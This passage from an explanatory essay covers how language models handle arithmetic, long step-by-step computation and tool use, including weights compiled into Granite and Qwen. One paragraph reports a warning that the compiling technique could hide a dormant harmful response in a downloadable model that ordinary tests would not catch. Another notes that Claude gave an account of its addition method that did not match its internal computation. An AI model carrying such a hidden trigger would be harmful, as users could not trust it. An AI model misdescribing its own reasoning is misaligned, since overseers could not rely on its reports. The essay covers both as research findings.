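| AIFS | ERA5 and ECMWF analyses | Analysis | In regular service |
| WeatherNext 3 | ERA5, ECMWF analyses and short forecasts, and observations | Analysis and recent satellite images | In regular service |
| AI-DOP | Observations | Observations | Global prototype in real time |
| ObsCast | Observations | Observations | Regional research system |

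Direct forecasting systems have made some useful forecasts without a physical model, but the leading global systems still start from a physical analysis. WeatherNext 3 is partway between the two, because it needs a physical analysis, which arrives only every six hours, but also uses satellite images, which let it update every hour.

### Approximate simulators and exact tools

A network can be more accurate than a weather simulator because forecasts are judged against the actual weather, which the simulator only estimates. A network that exactly reproduced every IFS forecast would also reproduce the mistakes in those forecasts. A correct calculator makes no errors, so a network could only compete with it on speed, cost or convenience.

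Unlike the answer to a multiplication, the weather data used to check a forecast are themselves uncertain. Wessel and colleagues counted heat records in 2022 in two standard reconstructions of the weather, ERA5 and ECMWF's operational analyses. One contained 622,799 and the other 795,818, but only 317,268 appeared in both. The choice of reconstruction sometimes changed which forecasting system performed better on records.

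Weather forecasting thus supports Sutton's suspicion of simulators, though the networks learned largely from data that a simulator helped to make. It is much weaker evidence that general models will absorb specialised tools. GraphCast, GenCast, AIFS and WeatherNext are specialised networks that can't answer questions in words or write code. A language model asked about tomorrow's weather in Paris still has to call an external forecasting service, even if that service now runs a neural network instead of a physical simulator.

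## Arithmetic: learned, sent to a calculator or compiled into the weights

Language models pick up some arithmetic during training because the text they learn from contains a lot of it. Since 2022, developers have also let models write short programs that a computer then runs. In 2026, a few researchers wrote arithmetic directly into a network's weights, without training.

### Why the first digit is the hardest

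People who multiply on paper start at the right. For 348 × 29, the columns go like this:

1. Units: 8 × 9 = 72. Write 2 and carry 7.
2. Tens: 4 × 9 + 8 × 2 + 7 = 59. Write 9 and carry 5.
3. Hundreds: 3 × 9 + 4 × 2 + 5 = 40. Write 0 and carry 4.
4. Thousands: 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. Write 10.

348 × 29 is 10,092. A language model normally writes the answer from left to right, so it has to start with the 1, which is there only because a carry raises the thousands column from 6 to 10. A small change in the question can alter the whole answer. For example, 344 × 29 is 9,976 and 345 × 29 is 10,005, which share no digits.

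If the model answers without writing out intermediate steps, its layers have to work out every carry that affects the first digit before the model writes that digit. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products and multiplying two six-digit numbers takes 36, but the number of layers stays the same. Addition is easier because each column has only two digits and the carry is never more than 1, although in 999,999 + 1 a carry still has to pass through every digit.

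The way software splits numbers into tokens adds to the difficulty. Sah (2026) gives two examples in *A CPU Inside an LLM*. In IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, a token can hold one, two or three digits, and numbers of up to six digits can split in 51 ways. The number 99939 becomes 999 and 39, so the first token stands for 99,900. If another digit followed, the same token would stand for 999,000. The network has to work out each token's value from the digits that come after it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B avoids these varying splits by giving every digit its own token.

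A chain of thought removes much of the problem because the model can work through the columns from right to left before it answers, but one mistake makes the result wrong.

### What networks learn

Researchers who have looked inside language models find that the models don't add the way children learn to at school. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal signals gave a rough sum of about 92, and another used the 6 and the 9 to get the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1, as people do when they write about addition, although the network had not done that.

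Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something similar in three open models. The models represent a number partly by its position on several circles. The position on one circle repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit. The models add two numbers by combining their positions, much as turning a clock hand adds hours.

These methods work well for short sums. An estimate within about four of the true answer, together with the last digit, is enough to determine the answer. For a 12-digit product, though, the estimate would have to be right to about 11 digits, which requires doing nearly the whole calculation.

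Success at unaided multiplication therefore depends heavily on the number of digits. In September 2024, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested OpenAI's models on pairs of numbers with up to 20 digits each. GPT-4o struggled once both numbers had more than four digits, while o1, which writes a long chain of thought before answering, could handle up to about nine. In February 2025, Deng repeated the test with o3-mini, which reached about 13. The best models of late 2026 can probably go well beyond that, since multiplication problems are easy to generate for training and the answers are easy to check.

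Much smaller networks can also learn the procedure if they are trained for it. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), Deng, Choi and Shieber trained GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, on multiplications with all the working written out. They then gradually removed the working until the network had to give the answer directly. It reached up to 99% accuracy on nine-digit by nine-digit problems, whereas the same network couldn't get beyond four-digit by four-digit problems with ordinary training.

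McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) took a comparable approach to addition in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*. They gave the network an extra signal that marked each digit's place within its number. After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, the network could add 100-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy.

A network can therefore learn to do a good deal of multiplication in its weights, even without writing out the steps. But these were small networks trained on a single task, like the chess networks that learned from Stockfish, and 99% accuracy would be far too low for a calculator.

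### From written programs to built-in code

In *PAL* (program-aided language models, 2022), Gao, Madaan and colleagues proposed that the model write a program and leave the calculation to a computer. A few examples in the prompt showed OpenAI's Codex how to solve word problems in Python. Given 348 boxes at 29 dollars each, it would set one variable to 348 and another to 29, then write a line multiplying them. A Python interpreter then ran the program and calculated the answer.

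On GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, this method scored 72.0%, compared with 65.6% when Codex did the sums in its written reasoning. Gao and colleagues then replaced some of the numbers with much larger ones. Codex lost about two thirds of its accuracy when it did the sums itself and about a seventh when it used Python. Larger numbers don't make a word problem harder to understand, so most of the difference must have come from the arithmetic.

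In PAL, the researchers chose to send every problem to Python. *Toolformer* (2023), by Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, let a model learn when to call a calculator. The model inserted trial calls into ordinary text, and the researchers kept for training those whose results made the following words easier to predict.

Commercial products soon followed. In June 2023, Google announced that its chatbot Bard would detect questions involving computation and run code in the background. A month later, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users access to Code Interpreter, which runs Python inside the chatbot. By April 2025, OpenAI was training its o3 model to run Python in the middle of a chain of thought and continue reasoning from the output.

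### Exact circuits in two small models

In November 2026, Sah, an independent researcher, wrote circuits for addition, subtraction and multiplication into Granite and Qwen. Sah calculated the weights from formulas, without any training.

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, 2,560 of them in both models, which every layer reads and adds to. Sah left these alone and added 1,140 entries in Granite and 2,555 in Qwen, which work like a processor's registers. Early layers recognise an expression such as "348 * 29 =" and gather its digits. Later layers compute the column totals and carries, and the last ones raise the probability of the correct next token. When the answer is complete, the circuit's output drops to zero and the model continues its sentence.

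The circuit finds a carry by counting thresholds. A column total of 59 is above 9.5, 19.5, 29.5, 39.5 and 49.5, so the carry is 5. But each layer first rescales its input by a factor λ, which depends on the text and can vary more than 250-fold, so fixed thresholds fail. Sah solves this by storing a known reference value r next to each number x. Rescaling multiplies both, and their ratio stays the same:

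λx / λr = x / r

A group of neurons, each more sensitive than the last by the same factor, computes this ratio accurately enough to put each total on the right side of the threshold.

Sah tested the circuits on 1,200 problems with positive and negative numbers of one to six digits. The circuits produced the right digits 99.17% of the time in Granite and 100% in Qwen. Granite's errors came from rounding. The models store numbers in a 16-bit format that can represent only multiples of 0.5 between 64 and 128, so rounding could move a total across a threshold. In one version, −348 × 29 came out as −9,082 instead of −10,092. When Sah ran the circuit with 32-bit numbers, Granite also reached 100%.

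These scores count only the digits that the circuit supplied. The language model sometimes added a digit of its own when it resumed writing, so the finished number was right in 97.08% of cases for Granite and 99.50% for Qwen. Qwen once turned a correct −4,483,818 into −44,838,180. Without circuits, Granite got 15.67% of the same problems right and Qwen 47.33%.

A second test compared the circuits with fine-tuning, which here meant training 6 to 7 million extra weights on 12,800 arithmetic problems.

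| Version | Granite 4.2 3B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 24.7% | 73.7% |
| Fine-tuned on 12,800 problems | 42.2% | 61.7% |
| Compiled circuits | 96.7% | 99.7% |

The fine-tuned Qwen did worse than the original, so something was probably wrong with the training, which also lasted only 400 steps. Deng and his co-authors taught nine-digit multiplication to a far smaller network, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well Qwen could learn arithmetic.

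Sah's more important comparison is with an ordinary calculator, using a hand-written program that detects the expression and passes it to Python. This scored 100% without any extra weights. But the model had nothing to decide, so the result doesn't show how reliably a model would call Python by itself.

### Limits and costs of the circuits

Sah's multiplication circuit accepts two numbers only if they have at most seven digits between them. It can multiply a four-digit number by a three-digit one, but not two four-digit numbers. It also doesn't handle decimals, numbers with commas, brackets, dollar signs or chains of operations. In such cases the circuit doesn't activate, and the model has to work out the answer without it. The benefit of these restrictions is that the circuits never switched on in 10,400 prompts they weren't meant to handle.

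The model therefore still has to put the problem into a form the circuit accepts, just as it would for an external tool. For example, the circuit did nothing when Granite wrote one step of a word problem as "3 dozen * $68 = $204".

This may partly explain why exact arithmetic barely helped on word problems. Across all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, Granite's accuracy rose from 73.16% to 74.15% and Qwen's from 75.59% to 76.35%. The numbers in these questions are mostly small, so the models probably get more answers wrong by misunderstanding the question than by miscalculating.

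An early version of the circuits made Granite much worse, lowering its score on 60 word problems from 68.33% to 36.67%. This version wrote its answers one digit per token, which is rare in Granite's input because Granite's own tokens hold up to three digits. Granite got 19 questions wrong that it had previously got right. In 18 of them the circuit's arithmetic was correct, but Granite misread the results. It read 6 and 4 as 6.4, and after the correct statement that 5 × 250 = 1250 it wrote "Wait, that's wrong".

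Sah gave the unmodified Granite some of the same answers split into single digits, and it made the same kind of mistake. Once the circuit wrote numbers in Granite's usual chunks, the score recovered to 70%. A correct answer from a calculator would also be of little use to a model that couldn't read it, although text from a calculator normally goes through the model's own tokeniser.

The circuits also use memory and time. The simplest way to install them nearly doubles Granite's weights, from 3.66 to 7.23 billion, although almost all the new weights are zero. A compact version stores only the 1.33 million new weights that aren't zero. With it, memory use on an Nvidia A100 chip rises from 6.83 to 7.89 gibibytes, and the time to read a 2,048-token prompt rises from 96 to 130 milliseconds. For Qwen, the time rises from 291 to 434 milliseconds. This delay affects every prompt, including those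 with no arithmetic, whereas a calculator adds a delay only when the model calls it.

### Percepta's interpreter

Sah's circuits can perform only the operations compiled into them. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that can run any program. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set into which programmers can compile languages such as C. Tzamos built it with others at the AI company Percepta, whose *Field Notes* (2026) advertises the transformer as running C programs "for millions of steps".

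The network receives the program as tokens. A program that adds 3 and 5 has four instructions: put 3 on the stack (a pile of working values), put 5 on top, add the top two values, and output the result. The network then writes a record of the program running, with the values 3, 5 and 8, the output 8, and a halt token. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

A real computer overwrites its memory as it runs, but a transformer can't change what it has already written. To read a memory address, it has to find the latest entry that stored something there. It finds that entry with attention, the mechanism a network uses to draw on earlier tokens. Each earlier token has a list of numbers called a key, and the current token forms another list called a query. Multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the products gives the earlier token's score. Language models usually blend information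 from many tokens according to their scores, but Percepta's network uses only the token with the highest score.

Two numbers per key are enough for this. Suppose that an entry for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and the network wants address i and forms the query (i, 1). The score is

2ij − j² = i² − (j − i)²

which is highest when j equals i. Attention can also keep running totals, by averaging a value over all the tokens so far and multiplying by their number. The network uses such totals to keep track of the height of the stack and its place in the program.

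The short keys also make the network fast. An ordinary transformer compares each query with every earlier key, so a record of a million tokens needs about 500 billion comparisons for each attention head, the unit that makes these comparisons. With two numbers per key, the keys are points on a plane and the query is a direction. The best match is the point furthest in that direction. It always lies on the outer boundary, where a rubber band stretched around the points would touch them. Percepta's software keeps this boundary up to date and searches along it. The number of comparisons for each query then grows with the logarithm of the number of points, which is about 20 for a million points.

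With this method, the network produces more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. It solved a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes by running a conventional solver step by step. But each instruction takes five tokens, so the network carries out only about 6,000 instructions a second. The processor itself can carry out billions, so the same program would run at least tens of thousands of times faster without the transformer.

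Tzamos thinks that calling a tool leaves the model "fundamentally handicapped", just as people built aeroplanes but still can't fly themselves. The comparison supports using tools just as well, since aeroplanes get people where they want to go. He also claims that multiplying two numbers is nearly impossible for language models without tools, but Deng's results had contradicted this more than a year earlier.

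His better argument is that a tool returns an answer with no explanation, while the transformer records every step. But programmers can get the same record from an ordinary interpreter by turning on tracing.

The title is also misleading, because the interpreter isn't a language model. It has seven layers and represents each token by 36 numbers, and it can't read a question in English. Tzamos suggests pairing it with a slower general model, which would have to write the program first, just as it does to use Python.

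### Loom

Turkcan (2026) built another computer out of a transformer in *Loom*. The idea goes back to Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, who showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that a transformer with hand-set weights can work as a computer if its output is fed back in as its next input. Their machine needed ten layers for its one instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different part of the program if the result isn't positive. In principle, that instruction is enough to write any program. Loom supports 22 instructions with eight layers.

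Loom stores its program and data in a grid of numbers with 155 rows and 1,024 columns. Each pass through the network carries out one instruction and updates the grid. All 22 instructions share one subtraction circuit, and the other layers prepare its inputs and process the result. There are only 65,536 pairs of 8-bit inputs, so Turkcan could check the circuit on all of them.

Both computers can run different programs without any change to their weights. They differ mainly in how they store memory. Percepta's record grows as the program runs, so lookups gradually take longer. Loom's grid stays the same size and each step takes the same amount of computation, but a program has to fit into 928 instructions. That is enough for Snake, which takes 210, and a Sudoku solver, which takes 284. Loom's default numbers have only 8 bits and can't go above 127, so a six-digit multiplication would need a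 program that splits the numbers into pieces.

| | Sah's circuits | Percepta's interpreter | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the procedure is | In the weights | In the input tokens | In the grid |
| What it can run | Addition, subtraction, limited multiplication | Programs compiled to WebAssembly | Programs of up to 928 instructions |
| Cost of a step | Fixed | Grows with the logarithm of the record's length | Fixed for a given grid |
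| Can it read English? | Yes, through the host model | No | No |

### A tool in another place

Sah's circuits count as absorption if the term means only that a model does a job with its own weights. But they are much closer to a calculator built into the model than to what Sutton had in mind, because Granite didn't learn to multiply. A person wrote the rules of arithmetic into its weights. Sah also keeps the circuit's entries separate from the ones that handle language, because mixing them damages the model's English.

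*LM²* (Chawla and Dhiman, 2026) is an unusually clear example of this arrangement. Chawla and Dhiman compiled a small story-writing network into 40 extra layers and placed them in front of the 24 layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B. A separate routing program uses Qwen to check whether a message requests a story. If it does, the extra layers write the story one character at a time. Qwen's own layers contribute nothing to the story, and a faster mode skips them. The paper calls this "internal tool invocation", which seems right, because a specialised network writes the story even though it is stored in the same file as Qwen. The file is 18.1 gigabytes, while Qwen3.5-0.8B alone would need less than two in the same number format.

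They also report how many tokens a general-purpose processor uses when it runs inside a language model. Two earlier projects, Qwenputer and QwenPU, compiled such a processor into Qwen3.5-4B. When QwenPU runs a tiny story-writing model as a program, it needs about 25,000 of the host's tokens for each character of the story. LM² needs one, because its circuit only runs the story-writing model. However, its network had to use restricted arithmetic that would still work after compilation, and it predicts text less well, at 1.145 bits per character compared with 0.894 (lower is better).

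Sah accepts that calling Python is "straightforward and incurs zero weight overhead" where software can do so freely. The case for circuits is that some organisations don't allow a model to run code, or need a system that works offline. A circuit also lets a server generate text for many users at once without pausing one user's text to wait for a result. Security is a good reason to avoid Python, which can do far more than arithmetic, but a plain calculator that accepts two numbers and an operation is hardly riskier than the circuit.

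Compiled circuits may create a new risk. Sah's circuits stay inactive until the right pattern appears, and otherwise barely change the model's behaviour. Sah warns that an attacker could use the same technique to hide a harmful response in a model that anyone can download, and that ordinary tests of the model's behaviour would be unlikely to find it. A company that compiles in a calculator to avoid running outside code still has to trust whoever edited the weights.

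More computing power won't give these circuits new abilities. Sah's main versions can't divide, so Sah had to design a separate eight-layer circuit for division. It got all 10,000 test cases right with 32-bit numbers, but only 56.1% in the 16-bit format that the models normally use.

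## Long chains of exact steps

Writing out a calculation step by step helps a language model only if the model gets the steps right. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, its chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Its chance of completing 5,000 is less than 1%.

The same reasoning gives the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if its accuracy at each step is p:

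H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. With 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance at 693 steps, and with 99.99%, at 6,931. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that an improvement that barely shows on a single-step test can therefore let a model complete tasks many times as long. Tasks that need high reliability have to be much shorter. At 99.9% accuracy, a model has a 95% chance of success only up to 51 steps.

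Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk that included a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" (autoregressive models write one token after another). Real models break both assumptions, which sometimes helps them.

### Checking and voting

Suppose the model checks every step and fixes nine out of ten mistakes. The error rate per step falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error rises from 37% to 90%. But a model that checks its own work may repeat the misreading that caused the mistake.

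Sinha and colleagues measured this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each standing for a number between −99 and 99, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word. But without a chain of thought, even Qwen3 32B, the best of the smaller models they tried, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by the fifteenth word.

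Earlier mistakes also made later ones more likely. When the researchers inserted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, the models, including larger ones, became less accurate at later steps. Asking the models to check their answers only partly solved the problem. Models trained to reason before answering weren't affected, perhaps because they never referred back to their earlier totals.

Reasoning also made much longer calculations possible. Given all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, or about one mistake in 10,000 steps if errors are independent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. Without reasoning first, even very large models failed beyond six numbers.

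Voting can reduce errors much further. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take at least 1,048,575. To have an even chance of getting them all right without correction, a model would have to average no more than about one mistake per 1.5 million moves.

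The system in that study generates each move separately. It collects answers until one leads the others by a set number of votes, discarding any that show signs of trouble. If each vote is independently right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes picks the wrong move about once in a million. A lead of four does so about once in 96 million, which gives a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle. The system completed it without an error.

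Voting works only if the votes are usually right. If a model gets a particular move wrong most of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles in which the prompt supplied the strategy, found that errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. The million-step system also needs a scaffold to split up the task and count the votes, and it makes more than a million model calls to solve a puzzle that a short program solves almost instantly.

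### What layers and written steps can compute

A network that answers immediately has only a fixed number of layers to work with, however long the question is, though each layer can do a lot in parallel.

A network with a fixed number of layers can handle some long tasks. It can add up 1,000 numbers without keeping a running total, for example, because it can combine many of them at once. Keeping track of swaps is harder. Suppose a document describes five people who repeatedly exchange rooms, and the question is who ends up where. A network could merge each pair of neighbouring exchanges into a single rearrangement, then merge those rearrangements in pairs, and so on. This takes about ten rounds for 1,000 exchanges, but longer documents need more rounds, and the number of layers stays the same.

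*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) summarises the theory. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can track five items through arbitrarily many rearrangements. For up to four items, a fixed number of layers is enough. Trained networks often learn shortcuts that work at the lengths used in training but fail on longer inputs.

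Written steps remove this limit. If the model writes down who is in which room after every exchange, it only has to apply one exchange to the latest list. Researchers had already proved that a transformer with enough written steps can run any algorithm, because it can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. But a Turing machine needs many extra steps to move along its tape, so a program that takes t steps on an ordinary computer could need about t² tokens.

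*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete et al., 2026) proves that far fewer tokens are enough. Its transformer imitates a computer that can go straight to any memory address, as real computers do. A program of t steps then takes roughly t × (log t)² tokens, or t × log t if it doesn't use multiplication or division. Ignoring constant factors, a million-step program takes about 4 × 10⁸ or 2 × 10⁷ tokens respectively, instead of 10¹².

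The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. It covers three idealised designs. The first writes ordinary tokens, but its layers must widen as the problem grows. The second reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and the third adds a recurrent layer, which carries a running summary from one token to the next. Some real models have a similar recurrent design. One of them, Qwen3-Next, did better on Sinha and colleagues' running totals than larger models that use only standard attention.

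The remaining obstacle is the number of tokens. Percepta's interpreter, for example, writes up to five for every instruction. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues from the number of tokens required that a model with a tool can do things that the same model can't do in text within any fixed token budget. A processor can easily run a program with ten billion steps, which is far too many to work through in a chain of thought.

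### Twelve models and a sorting puzzle

The theory gives no reason why a model that writes out its steps should fail after 20 of them. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that models do fail at about that point because of the transformer's design. They presented the work at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

Their main test is a puzzle in which a model turns one ordering of a list into another by swapping neighbours. To get from 3, 1, 4, 2, 5 to 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, for example, it can swap the 3 and the 1, then the 4 and the 2, then the 3 and the 2. The lists had 8, 12 or 16 elements, and the shortest solutions took between 1 and 60 swaps. A program applied the model's swaps to the starting list and accepted any solution that produced the exact target, even if it took more swaps than necessary.

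Planning is easy here, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order always brings the list closer to the target. The hard part is keeping track of the current list. Across all their tasks, Guo and colleagues found that the most common failure was putting an element in the wrong position (35% of failures). In another 21%, the model reported success too early.

Twelve models each attempted 5,000 puzzles in three separate runs. The table gives their accuracy on puzzles that need more than 20 swaps and the puzzle length at which unaided accuracy fell to 50%.

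| Model | Unaided | With a solver | 50% point (swaps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 42.1% | 94.2% | 31 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.7% | 93.1% | 29 |
| o3 | 38.4% | 92.8% | 29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.2% | 91.7% | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.8% | 93.6% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.2% | 91.4% | 25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.7% | 88.3% | 23 |
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 89.7% | 22 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 27.8% | 87.9% | 28 |
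| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.6% | 85.2% | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 78.3% | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.2% | 76.1% | 19 |

It seems odd that Llama 3.3 70B took more swaps than GPT-4o to fall to 50% accuracy but was less accurate beyond 20 swaps. Both results can hold only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply soon after 28 swaps.

Telling the models the number of swaps in the shortest solution raised their scores by between 3.6 and 6.9 percentage points, while encouraging them to reason for longer raised scores by about one point.

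The solver was far more useful. It never made a mistake, so the remaining errors came from how the models handled its input and output. GPT-4o's accuracy with the solver fell from 94% on puzzles of up to ten swaps to 82% on those of more than 50, while its unaided accuracy fell from 88% to 7%. The solver helped at every length, even below the 50% point, where unaided answers were still more likely to be right than wrong.

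### The error formula

Guo and colleagues assume that a model becomes more likely to make a mistake as its reasoning gets longer. The error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γd / L

where ε₀ is the error rate at the outset and γ/L is the amount it rises with each step. For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001, so the error rate is about 2% at the start and 4% by the twentieth step. Adding up the error rates gives an upper limit on the chance of completing d steps without a mistake, which is approximately

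exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

To find the length at which this equals 50%, take logarithms:

0.0005d² + 0.02d = ln 2 ≈ 0.693

The positive solution is d = (−0.02 + √(0.02² + 0.002 × 0.693)) / 0.001, or about 22.3 steps. For 95% reliability, the right-hand side is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051, and d is 2.4 steps. If the error rate had stayed at 2%, reliability would have fallen to 50% after about 35 steps.

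Guo and colleagues chose the formula's two values to fit GPT-4o's results, so the match between 22.3 and GPT-4o's measured 50% point of 22 is not a successful prediction. The formula also describes reasoning without any mistakes, whereas the test checked only the final result of the swaps. The figure of 2.4 is an extrapolation, but GPT-4o's 88% on the shortest puzzles does show that it could not reach 95% reliability on any but very short ones.

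### Whether there is a ceiling

A plain-language summary of *The Deterministic Horizon* on the ICML website attributes the collapse to a basic limit on how much exact information these systems can track and adds that "training them harder does not repair it", but there is little evidence for this.

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, the small Llama 3.1 8B, on just 5,000 worked solutions. Its accuracy rose by 6.2 points on the shortest puzzles but by only 0.9 points on those with more than 20 swaps. Deng and his co-authors made GPT-2 Small far better at multiplication by changing how they trained it, so Guo's one failed attempt is weak evidence about what the models' design allows.

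The proposed mechanism is also incomplete. Guo and colleagues suggest that attention spreads over more tokens as the reasoning gets longer, which makes the model read the current list less precisely. They found that attention spread out over time and that accuracy was lower when it was more spread out. But they estimate that this accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors, and they didn't measure what they think causes the rest. The network isn't too small to hold the list, either. With rough guesses about GPT-4o's size, their formula gives a single layer room for about 18,000 bits, and an ordering of 16 elements takes 44.

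Larger models also did better. The 50% point rose from 20 swaps for the Llama model with 8 billion weights to 28 for the one with 70 billion. If the trend that Guo and colleagues fitted to four such models continued, adding weights would keep raising the 50% point, but doubling it would take about 76 times as many.

The reasoning models ran at medium effort, so their 50% points are lower limits. All twelve models date from before 2026. Visible answers were capped at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off some of the longest attempts.

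The comparison with the solver also strongly favoured delegation. The prompt told the models to use a solver that could do the whole puzzle, so they didn't have to decide whether to call it or how to state the problem. Four of the models also tried tasks based on software bugs, websites and database queries, where their 50% points were between 19 and 30 steps. But programmers rarely have an exact solver for finding a bug.

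Tests from November 2026 suggest that the best models can carry out far more than 31 steps on at least some tasks. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* tested ten models on five documents, each describing 1,000 room swaps. Three models solved all five documents by reasoning alone, while five models solved at most one. Five documents are too few to measure reliability precisely, and room swaps may be easier to track than a list of 16 elements. Still, a model that got 31 swaps right only half the time would have almost no chance of solving even one of these documents.

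*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, on tracking several kinds of state. All four did well on the simpler kinds, such as whether a door is open after a series of openings and closings, which depends only on the last event. On harder kinds, they did no better than chance once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

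In theory, a fixed number of layers is enough for some of the harder kinds of problem, such as tracking a switch that every event flips. The theoretical limit on layers therefore can't explain why the models fail on these. More likely, training hasn't taught them a procedure that stays reliable at that length. The wording and layout of a problem also affected pretrained models' scores in these tests, so a single 50% point may not describe even one model on one task.

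### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A year before Guo's paper, researchers at Apple started a much bigger debate about the same kind of failure. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models could solve small towers, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, they typically made their first mistake around move 40 or 50.

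Two other results seemed worse. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm didn't help, even though they then only had to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have fundamental limits in exact computation.

Compounding error explains part of the collapse. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so with a constant error rate per move, the chance of success is roughly squared. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles. Squaring that gives 3% for nine disks, and squaring again gives 0.1% for ten, which would look like a sudden collapse on a graph even though the error rate per move hadn't changed. Compounding error doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks when it had got past move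 100 with ten.

Lawsen (2025) replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment for which he credits Claude Opus with most of the writing. He made three main objections:

- Long solutions don't fit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 disks, and the original test went further.
- Some puzzles were impossible. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own is there. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, there is no solution, but the test counted the models' answers as failures.
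- The test asked for the wrong kind of answer. Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

The second objection is correct. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which repeated the Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing tests, confirmed that a boat for three can take at most five pairs across. In a later version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, describing them as "less suitable for evaluating planning capabilities". They pointed out that most models had failed the three-pair puzzle, which takes only 11 moves.

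The first objection is much weaker. In his original comment, Lawsen put the token limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed, because he assumed that they rewrote the whole list of moves at every step. He withdrew that assumption after readers objected, and he accepts that the collapse comes well before the corrected limit. He falls back on the argument that models choose to stop early, and one did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But stopping early can't explain an error at move 40. The collapse also remained when the Apple team removed towers of more than 12 disks.

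Sinha and colleagues argue more convincingly that the models had the right plan, since they followed it correctly for dozens of moves, and then made a mistake in carrying it out. This also explains why the algorithm didn't help, because it gave the models a plan they already had.

The third objection matters most for whether models will replace solvers or keep calling them. Shojaee and colleagues didn't allow programs because they wanted to test reasoning, much as a teacher may ban software from an exam on integration. That is a fair test of whether a model can do a solver's job itself, and the models of early 2025 failed it. But Shojaee and colleagues also asked how a model that can't reliably carry out steps could be expected to write complex code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had failed their test, was among the models that wrote Lawsen a correct program for 15 disks. Writing out that solution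 move by move would have taken more than 300,000 tokens, at ten tokens per move.

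## Constraint problems: models that write input for solvers

A language model that hands a problem to a solver does not have to carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, but it does have to state the problem correctly. Most constraint problems are described in ordinary language, so the model has to translate them into the solver's input.

### How a solver schedules four exams

A satisfiability solver, or SAT solver, is a solver whose input consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions on them.

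Suppose a school has to hold exams in art, biology, chemistry and drama on one day. It has two rooms, so at most two exams fit into the morning and two into the afternoon. One student takes both chemistry and drama.

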